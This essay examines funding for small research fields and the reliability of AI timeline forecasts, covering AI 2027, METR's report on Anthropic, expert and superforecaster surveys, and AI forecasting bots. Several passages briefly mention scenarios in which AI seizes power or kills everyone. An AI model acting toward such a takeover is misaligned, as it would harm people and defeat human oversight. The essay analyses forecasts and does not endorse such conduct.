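There is some support for using a logarithm. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that it roughly describes returns in any field with many different problems, and cites data on drug approvals and past research. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. But in 2021 Open Philanthropy used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell, which recommends charities. Doubling a field halves the value of its next member under a logarithm, but reduces it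 by only about 23% under the GiveWell curve. If history and futurism both followed the GiveWell curve, history would need to matter only 5.6 times as much as futurism for the ratio of 100 to 1 to be right. Nobody has measured which curve either field follows.

Both curves also depend on the assumption that the first few people in a field do the most good, which may be quite wrong for futurists. As Feng points out on the Effective Altruism Forum, some projects need a large investment before they produce any benefit. Suppose the first 200 futurists achieve nothing, because they must first work out a reliable method, and that the value then grows logarithmically, as before. If history matters 100 times as much, the 100 futurists who seemed to be exactly the right number would achieve nothing, and it would be best to employ none. If the two fields matter equally, it would be best to employ thousands.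 In both cases, adding another 50 to the existing 100 would be a mistake unless more followed.

A field can also be small because its problems are hard and the people who tried them gave up. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that even when each extra dollar in a field does less good than the last, the next dollar doesn't necessarily do more good in a neglected field than in a crowded one. The case for hiring futurists therefore depends more on whether they have methods that work than on how few of them there are. Where they don't have such methods, the first few posts should probably go to people who test methods, for example by scoring old forecasts, before anyone pays for a department.

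### Where new money would go

More money for studying the future wouldn't necessarily go to the questions that made people want to study it. Bostrom feared the money might go to minor risks that suit established disciplines, or to disasters that would be terrible but carry little or no risk of ending humanity's prospects. Machine superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism and future synthetic biology might then get much less than he thought they deserved.

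A funder might reasonably prefer some of those smaller problems. Halving a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people saves 5,000 lives on average, while research on a much larger danger saves nobody if it doesn't reduce that danger. Bostrom's ranking depends on giving enormous weight to people who may never be born, and on believing that researchers can make at least a little progress on the largest risks.

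His other warning applies even to people who reject that ranking. He feared that governments could use speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts at prevention could leave humanity in more danger. *Endgame Philosophy* goes further, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that attempts to solve existential risk once and for all lead toward genocide, and that people should build durable public institutions instead. This is a fair warning about how governments might use estimates of risk, but it seems too harsh on people who only want to know how likely a pandemic is.

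Donors can partly guard against their money being diverted by paying for an answer to a particular question, as Open Philanthropy did when it hired Mullins to check old forecasts. A university given the same money for "the study of the future" might well hire another climate modeller, whose colleagues could at least judge the work.

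## What a small field means for forecasts of transformative AI

Far fewer people can judge a forecast of transformative AI than can judge a climate modeller's work. Thousands of people do work similar to a climate modeller's, but the groups that forecast transformative AI full time have only about 45 staff. If the field were as big as climate science, several teams would build separate models of when AI might take over AI research, and others could compare the results. Rival teams would look for each other's mistakes and redo each other's calculations from the original data. Someone would also have time for neglected questions, such as how quickly China can build data centres.

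More researchers wouldn't necessarily make forecasts much better, because averaging forecasts cancels out the mistakes that differ from person to person but not the ones everybody makes.

### Mistakes that don't cancel out

Suppose n forecasters each name the year in which transformative AI will arrive, and each is typically wrong by s years. Let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. It is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. The error of their average then has this variance:

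variance = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

To see why, add up the n errors and square the total. This gives n squared errors, which average s² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, which average r × s² each. Dividing by n² gives the formula. The square root of the variance is the typical error in years. If s is 10 years, the average is typically wrong by this much:

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 500 forecasters |
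|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 7.7 years | 7.1 years |
| r = 0.1 | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from five forecasters to 500 makes their average forecast more accurate by about eight months. Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 do better than 500 whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. No number of forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 can do better than two whose errors are independent.

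Until transformative AI arrives, nobody can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors about when it will arrive. But forecasters probably make similar errors if they use the same data, read each other's work and entered the field for the same reason, such as expecting transformative AI soon. Someone who expects it in 2150 is unlikely to take a job forecasting it.

Agreement among forecasters doesn't show that they are right. If each forecast is typically wrong by s years and the errors have correlation r, the typical spread of the forecasts is s√(1 − r), so it shrinks as the errors become more alike. If s is 10 years and r is 0.9, the spread is only about 3 years, but the average of five forecasts is typically wrong by 9.6 years.

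The formula covers only the benefit of averaging. A larger field would also have more critics, who can reduce s by finding mistakes in individual forecasts.

### Karnofsky's missing field

In a 2021 essay, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, doubted that AI forecasting was well suited to being an academic field and asked what to do without one. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

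Those numbers were based on several kinds of evidence. A survey of AI researchers implied about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The "Bio Anchors" report estimated the cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain and when somebody could afford it, which gave about a 50% chance by 2055. Another report, based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much effort they had put in, gave an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other reports covered economic growth and past hype about AI.

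Anyone checking these forecasts would have needed to know about AI, neuroscience, animal behaviour, economics, probability and history. Karnofsky said that no job or credential made someone an expert on the whole question, and called the lack of a field "a scary fact". AI researchers had some of the relevant knowledge, but he thought relying on them alone would be like asking solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change.

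Karnofsky then imagined a sceptic who finds the idea too wild and suspects that people who think they live in the most important century are deluding themselves. The sceptic doesn't feel able to assess the arguments and worries about how small, homogeneous and insular the discussion is. The sceptic asks Karnofsky to come back when hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached the kind of consensus that exists on climate change. Karnofsky sympathised with everything except this request, and gave three replies.

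The first reason not to wait for a mature field was that there may not be time. If greenhouse gas emissions had started rising only recently and there were no climate scientists, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions. This argument won't persuade a sceptic who thinks transformative AI is almost certainly centuries away, but it has held up. Five years later, some forecasters expected AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, and there was still no mature field.

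The second reply was Cunningham's Law, a joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Karnofsky's colleagues had first tried describing their ideas to AI researchers and economists, but the ideas were too vague for anyone to refute. They then wrote detailed reports and paid outside experts to review them. Karnofsky hoped that if the ideas became better known, someone would find any remaining flaws. That is reasonable, but wider attention also brings supporters, and critics still need time to read a long report.

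In the third reply, Karnofsky argued that anyone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to notice something important. This is true, though waiting also helps them avoid many bad ideas. He did expect people to look hard for flaws before acting.

The sceptic's worry about insularity also applied to the evidence. Karnofsky disclosed that Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports. AI researchers, neuroscientists and economists had reviewed several of them, but two had received no outside review. In 2022 a team of volunteers red-teamed the essay, deliberately looking for weaknesses. They noted that six of the nine main pieces of evidence came from Open Philanthropy, and found that the essay had accurately reported the three that gave probabilities by year.

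Those three sources put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at between 8% and 25%. The volunteers thought Karnofsky's overall forecast was reasonable but wanted to know how he had weighted each source. They mostly checked whether the essay followed from the reports, not whether the reports were right. Bio Anchors says that anything from 2% to 45% might be defensible for 2036, and checking how someone else quoted that range cannot narrow it.

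### Whose values, and whose questions

Some of the harshest criticism of the neighbouring field of existential risk studies has come from inside it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at the field's best-known institutes in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argued that three uncommon beliefs dominated the field: that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that the best world is the one with the most total well-being (total utilitarianism), and that effects on the very distant future often matter more than anything else.

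These beliefs shaped the usual definition of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Most people would probably find that odd. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

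Cremer and Kemp also counted 1,046 citations for the two papers in which Bostrom defined existential risk, and 24 for one of the few papers that suggested an alternative approach. They admitted that the comparison was imperfect, and the alternative was newer. The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* adds that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that its rich donors often hold advisory posts too. It warns of "response risk", meaning that the field might recommend measures that do more harm than the dangers they address. Its proposed remedies include separating the study of extinction from the ethics of extinction, borrowing methods from climate science and disaster research, and giving a wider public more say.

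Cremer and Kemp accept that unpopular beliefs can be true, but think it risky to rely on a single unrepresentative view when nobody knows which moral theory is right. They also disagree that being unrepresentative matters little because these scholars are only exploring ideas. They reply that the scholars want influence and are getting it, since a report by the UN Secretary-General and a speech by a British prime minister had both included the scholars' ideas.

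A third answer, which matters more for AI forecasts, is that ethical views have no bearing on when a technology will arrive. A total utilitarian and a Catholic bishop could look at the same figures for computing costs and agree on when AI will match human researchers. The criticism therefore applies more to the questions forecasters choose than to their answers. A group in San Francisco that worries about extinction may study when AI could seize power and neglect when it will put Indian call-centre workers out of a job. Recruiting people with different values would mostly broaden the questions studied, though some might also bring data that the others hadn't thought to use.

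### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, gave critics of AI forecasts more specific claims to dispute. It describes how AI companies might automate their own research and soon build superhuman AI, and it has two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they keep racing. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before. Eli Lifland, another of the five authors, is a superforecaster who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. The team said their goal was predictive accuracy, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

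The dates came partly from a model that used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI systems tasks and records how long each would take a person. A system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons had been growing exponentially, meaning that each doubling took about as long as the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would instead take less time than the one before.

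The difference is enormous. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, AI systems will be able to do tasks about 1,000 times as long after five years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into the same five years, and AI systems will be able to do tasks of any length by then, however short the tasks they can do today. (The 10% and the six months are only illustrations.)

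The most thorough criticism of the model came from a computational physicist who wrote it in their spare time and claimed no special expertise in AI. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) went through the model's code, which was only about 300 lines long, and objected that there was little evidence for the accelerating curve. In another part of the model, the modellers had replaced a curve fitted to data with their own judgement. They had also posted a graph on social media that didn't show what the model typically produced.

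Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded some of these points, dropped one of their arguments for faster growth, and paid titotal $500. But they said that nobody can forecast transformative AI without judgement, and that their model was still the best in the world. *The practical value of flawed models* also granted many of the faults but defended using imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but said it sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

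It is fair to ask critics for a better model, because governments and companies have to plan for some date. But being the best model in the world means less when so few people have tried to build one. It also isn't reassuring that titotal did the closest check in their spare time. The exchange went well because the modellers had published their code and titotal was willing to read it, and neither is certain to happen again.

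### Later, then sooner

titotal had also criticised the model's assumptions about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. Lifland replied that they hadn't examined this part of the critique closely, but that the speed-ups seemed reasonable. Six months later, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the old model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later. A large part of the change came from assuming smaller speed-ups. Whether titotal prompted this or not, a part of the model that few people had examined turned out to be worth several years.

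Some people treated the later dates as an admission of failure. Gary Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecasters now expected superintelligence in 2034.

The title was part of the trouble. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were somewhat later. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows how far apart the most likely year and the median can be. In one of Kokotajlo's later forecasts, 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening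 by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

Kokotajlo has published his median forecasts for three milestones often enough for anyone to follow the changes. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the early medians, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the one from April 2026. The first milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. The second, an automated coder, is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The third, a superhuman AI researcher, is good enough that the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

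| When Kokotajlo gave the forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) explained that time horizons had become awkward to forecast with, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They preferred to estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers, and assumed that the gain (this number minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain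 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the gain was doubling every three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible for an individual forecaster, but it makes the forecasters' errors more alike.

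Kokotajlo was also struck that three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed and companies' revenue, gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same three people chose the numbers for all three methods. They acknowledged in a footnote that they might have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also shows which questions such a small group has to leave open. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. The forecasters thought this hadn't happened, because they would probably have heard about it, but said they weren't experts on China. They didn't grade their forecast of the largest Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data. A field with a few hundred people would surely include someone who could read the Chinese sources.

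### One report from inside Anthropic

The biggest change came from a single report, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

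Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) also estimated a speed-up of 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and they called the METR report the biggest single reason.

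So the smaller speed-ups that had pushed back the model's dates in 2025 now looked too small. Criticism had made the modellers' reasoning clearer but their forecast less accurate on this point. A revision isn't necessarily an improvement, though that is no argument against criticism, since a forecaster can be right for poor reasons.

The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together. In August, the median dates for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's median for the harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, had been about 2030 and was now 2027, the same year as the others'. They have all learned something if METR is right, but they have probably all made the same mistake if it is wrong.

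In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He added that those people should have changed their minds months earlier, when the AI companies themselves were describing how fast they were moving.

Few outsiders can check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on the missing material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown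 Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse.

### Who relies on whom

Several groups work on these forecasts, but they take much of their material from one another:

| Group | What it contributes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
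| Epoch AI | Data on trends, and an index that combines many benchmarks | Benchmark scores |
| METR | Time horizons and reports from inside companies | Its own tests, company data and Anthropic's version of Epoch's index |
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios and a model of when milestones will arrive | METR's results, Epoch's index and surveys of Anthropic's staff |
| Forethought | Advice on planning for AI's effects | Other people's forecasts, including Kokotajlo's |
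| Forecasting Research Institute | Surveys of experts and superforecasters | Respondents' judgement, and in one study METR's help |
| Academic economists | Theories of growth and automation | Mainly national statistics and economic history |

The groups also work together. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI matched top human researchers. Because there are so few specialists, the respondents to a survey will often have read each other's work.

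Economists are probably the most independent of these groups, because national statistics don't depend on METR's tests or on what Anthropic's staff report. But their data reveal changes more slowly. A company could automate most of its research months before anybody noticed the effect on national output.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the shared data have misled people. Benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Naam cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google indicating that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in practice than the charts imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would suggest.

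This is the kind of independent evidence the field needs, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable figures, while METR's report covered only Anthropic. Perhaps the companies are moving at different speeds, or benchmark scores and office work reflect different things. Better tests may not resolve this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

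In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises treating lasting disagreement among informed people as a reason to consider a wide range of dates. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for automating all remote work. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI had a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He made that forecast before METR's report on Anthropic, but his advice still applies. If the forecasters' errors are highly correlated, anyone relying on their forecasts should consider a wider range than their disagreements suggest.

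### What the companies stand to gain

AI companies supply much of the evidence, and their leaders make some of the best-known forecasts. The companies also need money from investors, who will pay more for a company they expect to build something extraordinary. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out. Marcus wrote that *AI 2027* practically served as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, although Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and the scenario includes an ending in which AI kills everyone.

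A motive doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. Short timelines also give governments a reason to regulate AI companies, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was still at work. But the motive is a reason to prefer measurements to opinions. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. An earlier METR study measured programmers' speed and found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. The tools have improved since then, and METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Still, these two factors may not explain all of the tenfold gap, and employees may well overrate their own company's product.

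Hiring more forecasters wouldn't help much if they all had to rely on the same polls. It would help more if other companies let in evaluators, as Anthropic did, and if all the companies measured productivity the same way. Anthropic could also publish the redacted evidence in a year or two, once the evidence no longer helped competitors. Until then, it could show the evidence to a second group, which could check METR's conclusions without publishing secrets.

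## Whether specialists, generalists or AI systems forecast AI progress best

A funder who wanted more AI forecasting could pay AI researchers, who know the technology, or superforecasters, who have done well in forecasting tournaments but are mostly generalists. A third option, now cheap, is to ask an AI system. Researchers have tested all three, though mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years.

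### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with generalists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

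By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems then achieved:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
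| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, but the experts did so by less. For each of the four results, we can divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the product would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results weren't independent, because better language models probably contributed to all of them. If they amount to one surprise, the ratio is only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, depending on which result we use.

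On the climate technology questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the experts overestimated by more. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, but there they were more accurate. Perhaps people who expect a technology to advance quickly are more likely to make a career of it. If so, some of the experts' advantage on AI came from working in a field that happened to move fast.

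Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate when the experts answered questions in their own fields. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat forecasts that simply assumed no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many questions favored these simple forecasts because they were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat extending the current trend.

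This is a fairly good argument for paying people to collect data on trends, as Epoch AI does, and for combining several people's forecasts, but a weaker one for hiring specialists to make the forecasts.

### Asking the people who build AI

Only some of the tournament's experts worked on AI. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led much larger surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, from 2016. Grace's team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They mainly asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation.

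Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the questions in 2023 and compared the answers with those from a second round in 2022. The dates are those by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

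The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third rounds. The researchers seem to have changed their minds when everybody else did, though some of them had been building such systems for years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar date of 2060 from another team's survey of AI researchers in late 2019. That team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their date had slipped from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change may have been due to chance.

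The two columns of dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in every round, respondents' date for occupations was at least 69 years later than their date for tasks. Grace and her colleagues don't know why. Some respondents may have been thinking of when employers would use the machines, though the question included an instruction not to.

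Smaller changes of wording also affected the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for particular years, which implied a 50% chance in 34 years. People with a settled view of the subject should give about the same answer either way. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

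In 2016, neither a researcher's seniority nor how often other scholars had cited them predicted the date they gave. Where they had gone to university predicted it much better. Those who had studied in Asia gave 30 years, and those who had studied in North America gave 74. A difference in knowledge of machine learning seems unlikely to explain the gap, though the gap doesn't prove that either group was wrong.

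The researchers may also have overrated the difficulty of their own work. In 2016, those from Europe thought machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job in 80 years, and those from North America said 124 years. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics. Yet by November 2026, METR was estimating how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

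The clearest example of a badly wrong forecast is in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers estimated that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

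There is some reason to trust AI researchers' forecasts. Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that AI's performance on some tests had improved regularly, as computer hardware has, and that researchers could use such trends in their forecasts. But in 2024, Grace's team warned that the researchers it had surveyed were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and might know little about the non-technical causes of progress. Some may also have entered the field because they were optimistic about it, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

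### A standing panel

The surveys came years apart, and hardly anyone answered more than one. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The second round included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The others were economists, people in industry and staff of policy institutes.

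The question in that round was when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers, so specialist knowledge made little difference to the median. But the experts disagreed a good deal. For 2030, the most optimistic quarter gave at least a 50% chance and the least optimistic quarter gave at most 10%.

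These forecasts now look too low, but perhaps not by as much as it first seems. Some participants remembered that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and thought this made 2027 almost impossible. A participant could be right about the mathematics and still give a low forecast because of the waiting period.

This excuse doesn't obviously apply to forecasts made closer to the event. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Yet many forecasters had long thought AI might solve the next one. On *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question isinlor posted in 2020 on the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate was 38% in about November 2025. As with the older technology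 forecasts, people were better at predicting what might happen than when it would happen.

By spring 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP had come to expect slightly faster AI progress than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May, including when they expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

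Both groups also forecast the longest such tasks AI would manage by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had already made about four-fifths of the progress that either group expected by December.

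LEAP's long-range forecasts are much less bold. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that can outperform nine in ten professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who forecast AI full time, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The milestones differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of twenty years or more between the forecasts.

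Nobody can yet say which group is right about the later dates. At least once in 2026, the full-time forecasters themselves underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 is more encouraging about people who follow AI closely. Its questions covered developments that matter in the *AI 2027* scenario, so it probably attracted people who took that scenario seriously. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The respondents knew the technology well enough to forecast benchmark scores a year ahead. Their larger errors were about customers and the public, and adding more machine-learning specialists probably wouldn't have corrected those.

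### Why good forecasters were too slow

Superforecasters usually start with how often something has happened in the past, then adjust slightly for what is different now. Over the last few years, this has led them to underestimate how fast AI would progress. Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations, the first of which is bad luck. A good forecaster who gives many events a 5% chance should expect one in twenty to happen, and because AI's abilities tend to advance together, several of those events may happen at once. The other is that this method works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the "scaling laws" that relate an AI system's performance to the computing power used to train it.

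If forecasters were just unlucky, a funder should keep paying people with good general records, but if they used the wrong method, the funder should prefer people who understand AI, even those with worse records on elections and oil prices. Bad luck becomes a less likely explanation each time the same people are wrong in the same direction. But the forecasts in the survey about 2025 were roughly right on benchmarks, which suggests that people can correct the error without a special theory of AI.

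METR's small pilot survey of specialists and superforecasters can't show who forecasts AI progress best, because its questions depend on AI first reaching hypothetical levels of ability. A better test would be to ask full-time AI forecasters, AI researchers and superforecasters the same questions for five or ten years and score their answers. There are so few full-time AI forecasters that a dozen would be a large share of the profession.

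### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters of short-term events. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems forecast events over about four months. On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth, the first time one had won. Entrants forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. His system beat those of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

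Hundreds of people entered, but they weren't necessarily the best human forecasters. Metaculus therefore also runs a direct comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the results for May to August. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

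Here p_bots and p_pros are the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If these are equal, the score is 0. The bots averaged −0.26 per question, roughly the score for giving 59.8% to outcomes the professionals gave 60%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than 90% of the time. A year earlier the bots had averaged −20.03, which corresponds to giving 49% to outcomes the professionals gave 60%.

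The best human forecasters may still be slightly ahead. Four of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot, even though with 274 bots, luck alone might have put one on top. A team of all 274 bots averaged −12.08, much worse than the top ten. So adding less accurate forecasters can make a team worse, which may be true of human teams too.

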